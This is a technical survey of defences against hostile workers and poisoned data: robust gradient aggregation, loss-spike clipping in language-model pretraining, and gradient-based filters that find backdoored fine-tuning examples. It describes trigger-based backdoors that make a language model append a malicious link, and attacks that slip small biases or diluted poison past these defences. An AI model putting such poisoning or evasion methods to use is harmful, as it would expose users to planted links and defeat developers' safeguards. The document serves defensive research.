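*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single hostile worker with access to the other workers' gradients can make the average equal any vector. The same is true of any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights.

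Suppose four honest workers send the numbers 0.6, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which have a mean of 1.0. An attacker who controls a fifth worker can move the mean to −10 by sending −54. The table shows how several rules handle these five numbers.

| Rule | What it does here | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | averages all five numbers | −10 |
| Median | takes the middle number | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | drops the highest and lowest and averages the rest | 0.9 |
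| Krum | takes the number with the closest neighbours | 1.1 |
| Centred clipping | limits each number's distance from 1.2, the previous result, to 0.5 | 0.96 |

For gradients, the server applies the median or the trimmed mean to each coordinate separately, and the trimmed mean drops the same share of values at both ends. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how accurate a model can be under these rules. With m workers, N examples per worker and a hostile share α, no method can reduce the error in the parameters below the order of

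α/√N + 1/√(Nm)

for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction. With 100 workers, 10,000 examples each and 10% hostile workers, both terms are 0.001, so the hostile workers roughly double the unavoidable error. The trimmed mean achieves this rate. The median adds a term of order 1/N, which is small here but matters when each worker has little data.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, chooses one worker's gradient. If at most f of the m workers are hostile, it gives each gradient gᵢ the score

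s(i) = sum of ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² over the m − f − 2 gradients gⱼ closest to gᵢ

and uses the gradient with the lowest score. In the example, m = 5 and f = 1, so each number has two neighbours. The number 1.1 scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the number 1.0 scores 0.10, and −54 scores about 6,000. The restriction to near neighbours is essential. If the score counted all the distances, one hostile worker could send a huge vector that moved the average far away, and another could send a vector at the new average, which would then have the lowest score.

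Krum's guarantee requires m > 2f + 2, where f of the m workers are hostile, and gradients with little noise. Under Blanchard and colleagues' formula, with 25 workers, 5 of them hostile, the noise in an honest worker's gradient must be less than about 1/11 of the length of the true gradient. If one example's gradient has noise of norm 10 and the true gradient has length 1, each worker would need a batch of about 12,700 examples. Krum may work with smaller batches, but the proof doesn't cover them.

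Using a single gradient also wastes most of the honest workers' computation, so Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring gradients. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adapts Multi-Krum to tolerate any minority of hostile workers, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) revisits it to look for an optimal definition of robustness.

Centred clipping applies the clipping of DP-SGD to distances from a reference point rather than to distances from zero. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from the result v of the previous step and compute

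v + (1/m) · sum of (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖)

where τ is now a limit on distance. One hostile worker can then move the result by at most τ/m. No honest gradient drops out completely, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of workers, whereas Krum compares every pair. The proof covers hostile shares up to 10%, but it only limits the squared error to thousands of times the hostile share multiplied by the squared spread of the honest gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues say that they did not try to reduce this constant.

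In a data centre, the workers are usually trustworthy and the main risk is poisoned data. Treating micro-batches as workers does not remove this risk, because these rules require most workers to be honest. If 1% of the training examples are poisoned and shuffled evenly into the data, more than half of the micro-batches will contain poison once each has 69 or more examples. The poison in each is diluted, but the guarantees no longer hold because they depend on the number of hostile workers. With smaller micro-batches, only a minority contain poison.

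### Small biases that accumulate

When a server uses the median, any number below 1.0 from a hostile worker has the same effect, so the worker can send 0.9, which would look entirely normal, instead of −54. Known attacks exploit this by keeping the hostile gradients within the ordinary spread of the honest ones but always shifting them in the same direction.

Suppose 25 workers send gradients, and 20 of them are honest. Along one direction, the honest gradients vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, while the other five workers add a bias of 0.5. If the server averages everything, the bias shifts each update by 0.1 and the honest noise shifts it randomly by about 0.18, so the bias is hard to see. After 100 steps with nothing else changing, the biases add up to 10, while the noise grows only to about 1.8.

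Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can fully prevent this if it ignores which worker sent which gradient at earlier steps. For every such rule, there is a strongly convex problem on which training, however long it lasts, leaves an error at least proportional to the share of hostile workers and the variance of the gradients. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are all rules of this kind.

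Their reply is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

new average = β · old average + (1 − β) · new gradient

An honest worker's noise changes from step to step, so it largely cancels when averaged over steps, while a constant bias remains. If the true gradient changes slowly, β = 0.9 reduces the standard deviation in the example from 1 to about 0.23, and β = 0.99 reduces it to about 0.07. At β = 0.99, the bias of 0.5 is about seven standard deviations and easy to detect. Centred clipping also uses past information because it starts from the previous result, but this alone does not identify a worker whose gradients are biased in the same direction at every step.

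Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, each using batches of 32 images. Five workers were malicious in most tests, and eleven in one. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping with momentum performed best in almost all tests, and under the two attacks that use small biases it performed nearly as well as training without attackers.

Worker momentum works only if the hostile workers stay the same. If a different group could be hostile at every step, the impossibility result would apply to all methods, including those that use past steps. Worker momentum therefore cannot be applied directly to poisoned data that training reshuffles into new micro-batches. A filter would have to track individual examples instead, as BaDLoss does by tracking each example's loss.

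### Honest workers with unusual data

Most of these rules estimate the middle of the gradients, which may not represent all the data. If about half the workers send +1 and the others send −1, the mean is close to 0, but the median of an odd number of workers is always +1 or −1. This gap occurs even when every worker is honest, and adding more honest workers does not fix it.

Karimireddy and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. Half of the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, an eighth to a third, and so on. Sixteen honest workers each computed a gradient from a single image. With the median or Krum, the model learned only the two largest classes, because both rules treated the others as outliers. It reached 75% accuracy, which matches those two classes' share of the data. The trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit.

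Larger batches solve the problem if all workers draw from the same data, because the workers' average gradients become similar, but they also dilute the effect of poisoned examples. A filter can detect a single poisoned example more easily in a small batch, but it is also more likely to mistake a rare class for an attack. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the median and Krum adequate for standard image tasks with large batches, but advise caution with unbalanced datasets and language tasks, where gradients often have a few extreme values.

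If the workers have different data, larger batches do not help either. A hospital that treats a rare disease sends an unusual gradient however many patients it averages over. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proposed that the server shuffle the gradients, divide them into buckets of s, average each bucket and apply the robust rule to the averages. A rare gradient then contributes to its bucket's average instead of reaching the rule on its own.

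The table gives percentage test accuracy on handwritten digits, with buckets of two. In the columns without attackers, some classes were much rarer than others. In the last two columns, the classes were balanced, but 5 of 25 workers were hostile and copied one honest worker's gradient to give it too much weight. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest total distance to all the gradients.

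| Rule | Similar data, no attackers | Different data, no attackers | Same, with bucketing | Different data, attackers | Same, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

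Even without an attacker, the median scored more than 18 points lower than plain averaging, and bucketing recovered about 15 of them. Centred clipping did almost as well without bucketing as with it. The mean did best under this attack because copies of an honest gradient do little harm to an average, but a single large gradient would still corrupt it. Krum performed poorly under attack even with bucketing.

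With bucketing, one hostile gradient contaminates its whole bucket. If 5 of 25 workers are hostile, buckets of two give 13 averages, up to 5 of which are contaminated. Buckets of three give only 9 averages, so up to 5 contaminated ones can form a majority. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) criticises bucketing for lacking a worst-case guarantee and proposes averaging each gradient with its nearest neighbours instead.

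No rule can remove the conflict completely. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the server cannot distinguish an honest worker with very unusual data from a hostile one that imitates such a worker. They use this to prove that, in the worst case, some error remains, and it grows with the share of hostile workers and with the differences between the honest workers' gradients. More training does not reduce this error. The same conflict affects rare examples within a single dataset.

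If the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero as training succeeds, so the differences between them fade and a persistent attack stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can still reach the optimum, provided the differences shrink fast enough relative to the average gradient. But a rule that ignores a rare group from the start may prevent the model from fitting that group's data.

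### Hostile gradients and poisoned data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, under certain conditions, poisoning data is as powerful as controlling a hostile worker. This holds even though a hostile worker can send any vector, while a data poisoner is limited to gradients that training examples can produce.

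The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each user trains a local model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared global model. An attacker wants to move the global model to a chosen target. The theorem is that an attacker whose gradients converge to a fixed value can do this if and only if some poisoned dataset can bring the global model arbitrarily close to the target. It assumes convex losses, a constant learning rate and a system in which any user who provides enough honest data gets a local model that matches that data, whatever the other users do.

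The proof replaces the hostile gradient with labeled examples in two steps. The first step is to find a local model that, through the penalty, would pull on the global model in almost the same way as the gradient. The second is to label a large set of examples with this local model. Since the system lets users with enough data get the model they want, training on these examples reproduces the local model and therefore its pull.

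Farhadkhani and colleagues use the result to apply known limits on Byzantine training to poisoned data. No algorithm can guarantee a good global model if at least half the users are hostile. If fewer are hostile, the guaranteed error cannot be smaller than the ratio of hostile to honest users multiplied by the largest difference between the models that honest users want. With 10 hostile users among 100, this limit is one ninth of that difference. The limit therefore matters most where honest users disagree strongly, as they do about which posts count as hate speech. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that rejecting outliers in such cases can amount to ignoring the views of minorities.

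Another experiment had ten honest users, each with 6,000 images, and one attacker who tried to make the global model misclassify every digit. The attack succeeded when the penalty grew with the square of the distance between the local and global models. It failed when the penalty grew linearly with that distance, because a linear penalty limits each user's pull on the global model, much like clipping applied at the level of users.

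The equivalence does not limit how much data the attacker needs. In linear regression, a single example can be enough, but with many users it must be so extreme that a basic outlier test could flag it. An attacker can also use ordinary-looking examples, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of users. Someone who controls only 1% of a dataset may therefore be far less powerful than the theorem suggests.

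The theorem also does not cover deep neural networks as a whole, because their losses are not convex and different parameters can produce the same behaviour, so there is no single local model for training to recover. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that it essentially applies when users train only the last layer of an otherwise fixed network, provided the attacker can create inputs with the required internal representations. They report a successful attack on the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network. *Inverting gradient attacks makes powerful data poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) is about turning gradient attacks into data poisoning.

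## Skipping or clipping batches that destabilise language-model training

Developers of large language models often filter whole batches, usually to keep training stable rather than to stop attackers. They are concerned with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models counted a spike whenever the loss exceeded its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. Many spikes fade within a few steps, but *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with about 300 billion parameters, reports that longer ones can reduce benchmark results to nearly the level of random guessing.

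One abnormal gradient can do lasting harm because the Adam optimiser keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second to set the size of each step. With the usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, only 0.5% of an outlier's contribution to the first average remains after 50 steps, but 82% of its contribution to the second remains after 200. The model therefore takes a few steps that are too large and then many that are too small. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAM*, saw similar recovery times in a simulation.

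Skipping or clipping whole batches takes little extra computation, and skipping one discards little of the data. One training step of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team's later report, used about 34 million tokens, or 0.0002% of the pre-training data.

### The PaLM replay test

Chowdhery and colleagues at Google (2022) trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and saw the loss spike about 20 times. After a spike, they returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and optimiser) from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next few hundred batches, according to *COPUS* (2026) and *ZClip* (Kumar, Owen and colleagues, 2025).

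To test whether the data were to blame, they also trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, and the spike did not recur. They concluded that spikes come from rare combinations of particular batches with a particular state of the model and optimiser, rather than from bad data alone. A batch that a filter flags may therefore contain only ordinary text, and skipping it may work only because the model trains on different data while in that state.

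Replaying batches from a nearby checkpoint is a poor test of whether the data caused a loss spike, because the model has hardly changed. The K2 Team's experience with a 375-billion-parameter model supports this. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed ten times from a checkpoint at step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Training got past this point only after the team restarted from step 196,000, apparently with the same data, and new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later.

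The K2 Team also trained two pairs of models on identical batches in the same order. In one pair, the 7B model had 403 spikes and the 32B model had 100. In the other, a 3.7B model had 225, while a 36B model that uses only about 4 billion parameters per token had 30. These counts exclude stretches of training that the team later discarded. The batches alone cannot explain such different counts, but the comparison does not identify the cause because the models differed in size and design.

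Smaller experiments also suggest that spikes don't depend on the data alone. In *AdaGC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) resumed training with the same data and random seed, and a spike disappeared even though the only difference was tiny numerical variation in the code that computes attention. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the spikes. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes, but the model then learned less well. Adding learnable scaling parameters to the normalisation layers of a 162-million-parameter model greatly reduced the spikes, with the same random seeds and data.

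Data can still contribute to instability. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the open OLMo 2 models, found that repeated sequences of words or symbols can lead to spikes. The models' developers removed every document in which a sequence repeated 32 or more times. They also changed the initialisation and the normalisation layers, so the smoother training was not due to the data filter alone. Huang and colleagues saw fewer gradient spikes on a cleaner dataset, but some remained.

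### An adaptive threshold

Most developers clip the batch gradient at a fixed norm, often 1.0. This becomes less useful as gradients shrink. If the typical norm falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a batch with a norm of 0.9 is now far outside the normal range, yet it passes unchanged. ZClip, the method of Kumar and colleagues, instead compares each batch with recent ones. It records the first 25 norms to obtain a starting mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then handles each step as follows:

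1. Compute the norm g of the batch gradient.
2. Compute its z-score, z = (g − μ)/σ, which is its distance from the mean in standard deviations.
3. If z is at most 2.5, use the gradient unchanged.
4. If z is higher, shrink the gradient to the norm μ + (2.5²/z) · σ.
5. Update the mean and variance, giving the current norm a weight of 3% and the past 97%. If the gradient was too long, use its norm after clipping.

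Suppose the mean gradient norm is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.1 and a batch's gradient has a norm of 1.5. Its z-score is 5, so ZClip shrinks the norm to 1.0 + (6.25/5) · 0.1 = 1.125. The table compares this with other rules, including a simpler version of ZClip that clips to the threshold itself.

| Rule | Norm 1.2 (z = 2) | Norm 1.5 (z = 5) | Norm 3.0 (z = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed clipping at 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
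| ZClip | 1.2 | 1.125 | 1.03 |
| Clipping to the threshold | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Skipping above the threshold | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

ZClip clips more extreme batches to shorter gradients, closer to the average. Step 5 updates ZClip's statistics with the clipped norm so that outliers raise the threshold less. After a single outlier with a norm of 1.5, the threshold rises from 1.25 to about 1.26. It would rise to about 1.34 if ZClip used the original norm.

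If a batch's gradient points in a harmful direction, clipping still lets the model take a step of roughly normal size in that direction, whereas skipping prevents it. If the batch is harmless, clipping has almost no effect, but skipping discards all of its examples, and a model that passes through its data only once will not see them again. A threshold of 2.5 standard deviations would falsely flag about 0.6% of steps if norms followed a normal distribution, or roughly 74 of the 12,000 steps in Kumar and colleagues' experiments.

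The table shows results for a LLaMA model with one billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens at a learning rate of 0.001. HellaSwag and WinoGrande are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on WinoGrande. AutoClip sets its clipping threshold at a percentile of all past gradient norms.

| Method | Spikes | Test loss | HellaSwag (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
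|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 12 | 2.90 | 31.0 | 51.0 |
| Fixed clipping at 1.0 | 6 | 2.33 | 43.0 | 52.3 |
| AutoClip | 0 | 2.20 | 48.1 | 53.7 |
| ZClip | 0 | 2.18 | 49.3 | 54.9 |

This learning rate is rather high for fixed clipping, which did best at 0.0005. At 0.0005, ZClip reduced the training loss only from 2.27 to 2.24 and left the HellaSwag score almost unchanged. Its main benefit is allowing faster learning. At a learning rate of 0.003, training with fixed clipping failed, while ZClip matched the best fixed-clipping run's final loss with 18.6 billion fewer tokens. Both methods failed at 0.005.

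### Clipping parts of the gradient

ZClip uses one gradient norm for the whole model, so it can miss a problem in a small part of it. AdaGC, by Wang and colleagues, tracks each parameter tensor (a block of parameters, such as a layer's weight matrix) separately. It keeps a running average of each tensor's past gradient norms and shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds 1.04 times this average.

Suppose the whole gradient has a norm of 1.0 and one tensor's gradient norm jumps from 0.1 to 0.5. The total norm rises only to 1.11, an increase of about one standard deviation in the earlier example, so ZClip does nothing. AdaGC cuts that tensor's gradient to 0.104 and leaves the others unchanged, which, unlike ZClip, changes the direction of the overall gradient. AdaGC's average includes only clipped norms, so it can grow by at most 0.04% per step and would take more than 1,700 steps to double. Outliers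 barely shift it, but it also responds slowly when gradients grow for a legitimate reason.

SPAM, an optimiser by Huang and colleagues, clips individual entries of the gradient. It clips an entry when its square is more than 5,000 times Adam's running average of that entry's past squares, so only entries above about 71 times their usual size are affected. Every 500 steps, SPAM also resets both of Adam's running averages to zero, which erases the after-effects of earlier spikes, and then raises the learning rate gradually over 150 steps.

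In an earlier test on a 60-million-parameter model, Huang and colleagues set abnormal gradient entries to zero, and the model improved. They chose clipping for SPAM instead because zeroing also discards an entry's direction, which may be useful.

Wang and colleagues compared AdaGC with ordinary clipping of the whole gradient. Each score is an average accuracy over several benchmarks, and the last row uses a different set from the other rows.

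| Model | Spikes, ordinary clipping | Spikes, AdaGC | Score, ordinary clipping (%) | Score, AdaGC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54 | 1 | 48.4 | 50.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 3 | 0 | 49.7 | 51.0 |
| Mixtral 8×1B | 52 | 0 | 47.7 | 49.0 |
| ERNIE 10B, after 350 billion tokens | 2 | 0 | 25.7 | 28.2 |

The gain on ERNIE is less impressive than it looks, because ordinary clipping scored 28.1% with a more common optimiser setting, and all three versions were within 0.4 points of each other after a trillion tokens. AdaGC made no difference to the average score on Llama-2 1.3B.

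Reducing spikes did not always improve the model. ZClip cut the number of spikes on Qwen3-1.7B from 54 to 8, but the model's average score was the same as with ordinary clipping. AdaGC slightly improved a model trained with another optimiser, Muon, even though that training run had no spikes to begin with. Some of AdaGC's benefit may therefore come from limiting ordinary fluctuations.

The evidence on SPAM is mixed. Huang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Compared with Adam and ordinary norm clipping, SPAM reduced perplexity from 33.3 to 30.5 for a model with 60 million parameters and from 15.2 to 14.7 for one with a billion. But when Wang and colleagues tested SPAM with its default settings on Llama-2, it scored 0.7 points below ordinary clipping at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.8 points below at 7 billion.

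### Skipped steps in open training reports

Developers who publish their training records respond to abnormal batches in different ways. The rule in *OPEN-1B* (2026) skips five optimiser steps whenever the gradient norm exceeds 5. Two batches triggered it, with norms of 5.78 and 6.88, so the run skipped ten of its more than 53,000 steps. At least some of the skipped steps probably had normal batches, since the rule also skips the steps after the trigger. Ordinary clipping at 1.0 acted on only 0.16% of steps after the warm-up. The report suggests that these batches had few distinct tokens or some other anomaly.

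*Every FLOP Counts* describes a rule that fits the PaLM result better. When the loss spikes, the training code skips the update and later mixes the same data into other batches at random. The model still learns from these examples, but alongside different ones and with different parameters. This avoids losing harmless data, but it also brings back any poison in the skipped batch.

The K2 Team mainly went back to earlier checkpoints. Their 375B model needed 40 rollbacks beyond the latest checkpoint, and the deepest discarded 4,217 steps, or nearly 1% of pre-training. An automatic monitor tracked the loss instead of the gradient. The gradient norm was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when it rose, and the team suspects that even this rise was part of the spike itself. The OLMo 2 developers had found that sharp rises in the norm often preceded loss spikes and that larger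 models spiked more often. The K2 Team did not see this effect of size within its pairs.

### Why poisoned data need not cause a spike

The experiments on ZClip, AdaGC and SPAM measured stability, loss and benchmark scores. Neither these experiments nor the stability analyses in these training reports tested poisoned data or membership inference, so the results do not show that preventing spikes also protects against poisoning or leakage.

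A threshold based on recent batches may well miss poisoned data. Large batches dilute the effect of single examples, and poison spread evenly through the data is also hard to detect. Suppose a batch contains 2,048 text sequences whose gradients point in mostly unrelated directions, and the batch gradient has a norm of 1.0. Each sequence then has a gradient norm of about 45. If 20 of the sequences are poisoned and their gradients have this same norm but all point in one direction, at right angles to the rest, the batch norm rises only to about 1.09. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this is a z-score of 0.9, far below the threshold. If every batch contains a similar amount of poison, the running mean rises too, and even this small difference disappears.

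Wang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for AdaGC, which can suppress sudden outliers but cannot detect gradual drift or faults that leave the gradients looking normal. They are discussing numerical errors and software bugs, but the same reasoning applies to poison. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows that inserted data can leave little trace in practice. It reports no significant spikes in the loss or the gradient norm after adding the data for many separate experiments to the pre-training of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model.

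If poison did produce a large batch gradient, ZClip would shrink the contributions of all 2,048 sequences by the same factor, so the poison would keep its share of the update. Clipping each example's gradient separately would reduce that share. Unlike DP-SGD, batch clipping also provides no differential privacy.

An attacker might use the stability rules to disrupt training. Documents full of repeated sequences could cause spikes that force developers to roll back training or skip mostly clean batches. How well this would work is unknown, and the filter that the OLMo 2 developers applied before training would remove the most obvious of these documents.

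## Filtering fine-tuning data for language models

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a particular use with a much smaller dataset, typically a few thousand to a million examples. At this size, a developer can feasibly compute every example's gradient and remove suspicious examples before training starts. EPIC and AGPD do something similar for images, but they compare examples within a class, so they can't be applied directly to text generation, which has no classes.

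Most tests of such filters use question answering. An attacker publishes a dataset in which some questions contain a trigger, and the answers to those questions end with an invitation to click a malicious link. When a developer fine-tunes a model on this dataset, the model learns to add the link whenever a user's question contains the trigger.

### Clustering gradients by frequency

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, proposed a filter called GraCeFul. It uses the gradient of the output layer, the last weight matrix in the model, which converts an internal representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It works as follows:

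1. Compute the output-layer gradient of every training example before fine-tuning.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient matrix as a sum of waves of different frequencies. (JPEG images use the same transform.)
3. Keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each dimension, or 1/64 of the entries.
4. Reduce each example to 32 numbers by keeping only the directions along which the examples vary most.
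5. Divide the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discard the smaller one.

In Llama-2-7B, the output layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, so step 3 reduces each gradient from 131 million numbers to about 2 million.

Wu and colleagues chose frequencies because earlier work had found that language models learn backdoors faster than clean data in the frequency domain. The choice has little mathematical support. Tokens in a vocabulary have no natural order, so it is unclear what a low frequency across them represents. The transform, in its usual form, also preserves distances and angles, so any advantage over the raw gradients must come from discarding the high frequencies.

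With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter reduced the success rate of three attacks on Llama-2-7B from between 82% and 99% to zero on each of four datasets. Filtering one of the datasets took 40 minutes, compared with 252 minutes for the fine-tuning itself. But when Wu and colleagues used gradients from the first layer instead, the attacks still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

Its weak point is step 5, which always produces two clusters and discards one, even if the data contain no poison. It also assumes that poisoned examples are in the minority.

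### The entropy of one example's gradient

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids clustering by scoring each example separately. Sever uses singular values to find a direction shared by the gradients of many examples, whereas GradSentry computes them for the gradient of a single example, which is a matrix because the output layer's weights form a matrix.

Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each of them the outer product of two directions, and the singular values are the strengths of these patterns. If one singular value is much larger than the rest, the example pushes the output layer in essentially one way. If they are all similar, it pushes in many unrelated ways at once. GradSentry measures this with entropy:

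1. Compute the gradient of the loss on one example with respect to the output layer.
2. Keep the first eighth of its rows and the first eighth of its columns, to save computation.
3. Compute the k = 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σₖ.
4. Divide each one by their sum to get its share, pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σₖ).
5. Compute the normalised entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

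6. After scoring all the examples, choose a threshold and remove every example that scores above it.

H lies between 0 and 1. The table shows it for four singular values instead of 16.

| Singular values | Shares | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.92 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 |

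In the first row, the large share contributes −0.97 · log 0.97 = 0.030 and each of the three small shares contributes −0.01 · log 0.01 = 0.046. The sum is 0.168, and dividing it by log 4 = 1.386 gives H = 0.12. In the last row, each share contributes 0.347, so the sum is 1.386 and H is 1.

Multiplying all the singular values by ten leaves their shares unchanged, so H doesn't depend on the gradient's length. This distinguishes GradSentry from clipping, which uses only the length.

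To choose the threshold, GradSentry smooths the distribution of scores by replacing each example's score with a narrow bell curve and adding up the curves. If the poisoned examples have clearly higher entropy, the sum has two peaks, and GradSentry sets the threshold at the lowest point of the valley between them. If there is no clear valley, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. Choosing the threshold is the only step that involves other examples, and it uses only their scores.

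Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference in entropy to what the model learns from each kind of example. A clean example mostly reinforces patterns the pretrained model already has, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. A poisoned example has to train the model to link the trigger to the attacker's output while preserving its normal answers, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

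### Results on question answering

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on WebQA (3,401 training examples) and on FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ (5,000 each). They poisoned 10% of the examples with one of four triggers: rare letter combinations such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a film, several words spread over different parts of the prompt, or the whole input rewritten in the style of the Bible.

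GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate was 0%, compared with 50% to 99.5% without a filter. Both papers count only exact matches with the expected output, so their attack success rates are lower bounds. The table gives the range over the four triggers in per cent.

| Dataset | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul F1 | GradSentry recall | GradSentry F1 |
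|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 88.5–89.7 | 93.9–94.6 | 100 | 69.7–73.4 |
| FreebaseQA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8–99.9 |
| CoQA | 99.0–100 | 99.5–100 | 100 | 99.6–99.7 |
| NQ | 98.4–99.6 | 99.2–99.8 | 100 | 97.4–97.7 |

On WebQA, GradSentry flagged all 340 poisoned examples, but its F1 was near 70%, so only 54% to 58% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It also removed roughly 250 to 300 of the 3,061 clean examples. GraCeFul's figures imply that it removed no clean examples from WebQA but missed 35 to 39 poisoned ones. The attack still failed, so the remaining poisoned examples were too few to plant the backdoor.

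Accuracy on clean questions was at most 1.7 percentage points lower with GradSentry than without a filter. Small differences in this measure mean little. On FreebaseQA, GraCeFul removed every poisoned example and no clean ones in all four cases, yet the model's accuracy was 54.6% in one case and between 62% and 63.1% in the others.

The results held when Zhao and colleagues updated all the model's parameters instead of only LoRA matrices. Poisoned examples also had higher entropy in six other models, but the best threshold varied from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral to about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia-6.9B. The fixed threshold of 0.7 would therefore work much better for some models than for others.

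As with GraCeFul, the choice of layer was critical. On FreebaseQA, the F1 was 99.8% with the output layer and about 99% with the best parts of the last block, but only 18% with many of the middle layers. At 10% poison, flagging every example would also give an F1 of 18%. Research on estimating the influence of training examples has recommended the word-embedding layer, at the other end of the network, but backdoors that change the text of the answer may be easiest to detect where the model produces that text.

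GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example and was faster than GraCeFul in every test. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples, whereas clustering can require comparing every pair.

### What the entropy may be measuring

All four attacks used the same target output, the words ", and click (malicious_url) for more information" at the end of an otherwise normal answer. They differed only in the trigger, which hardly affected the results on any one dataset. The shared output may therefore explain most of GradSentry's success.

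The formula for the gradient supports this. For the output layer, it is a sum over the tokens that the model learns to produce:

G = (q₁ − y₁)h₁ᵀ + (q₂ − y₂)h₂ᵀ + … + (q_T − y_T)h_Tᵀ

Here qₜ is the list of predicted probabilities for the token at position t, yₜ is the one-hot vector of the correct token, and hₜ is the model's internal representation at that position. Each token adds one outer product, so a sum over T tokens has at most T non-zero singular values. H is therefore at most log T / log 16, which is 0 for one token, 0.5 for four and 0.75 for eight.

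Fine-tuning usually computes the loss only on the answer's tokens. The best thresholds for Llama-2-7B were between about 0.75 and 0.82, so an answer of eight tokens or fewer would stay below them whatever it contained. Many answers in these datasets are a name or a date. The malicious sentence adds perhaps a dozen tokens the model doesn't expect, which alone could raise the entropy a good deal.

If this reading is right, GradSentry would probably miss a backdoor that changes a single word, such as the one Waheed and colleagues planted in a classifier of film reviews, because clean and poisoned examples there would both have entropy near zero. It might also flag a clean example because its answer is long and surprising. Testing it on several target outputs of different lengths would settle the question.

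Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how GradSentry works and tries to lower the entropy of the poisoned examples. GradSentry found all the poisoned examples in all eight runs, and no attack succeeded. But this attacker kept the same target output, so the test did not vary the feature that the score seems to depend on most.

### Data without poison

A developer doesn't know in advance whether a dataset contains poison, and most datasets probably contain none. A filter should remove almost nothing from a clean dataset. Zhao and colleagues ran GradSentry, GraCeFul and CUBE, an older method that clusters internal representations, on the four datasets before poisoning them. The table gives the percentage of clean examples that each filter wrongly removed.

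| Dataset | GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.64 | 47.54 | 20.55 |
| FreebaseQA | 0.06 | 4.30 | 33.84 |
| CoQA | 0.06 | 22.36 | 43.24 |
| NQ | 0.58 | 8.34 | 8.84 |
| Average | 2.83 | 20.63 | 26.62 |

With 10% poison, GraCeFul removed no clean examples from WebQA, but without poison it discarded almost half of them, about 1,600. Two clusters describe a mix of clean and poisoned examples well, but the filter also splits unpoisoned data in two, along whatever difference happens to be largest.

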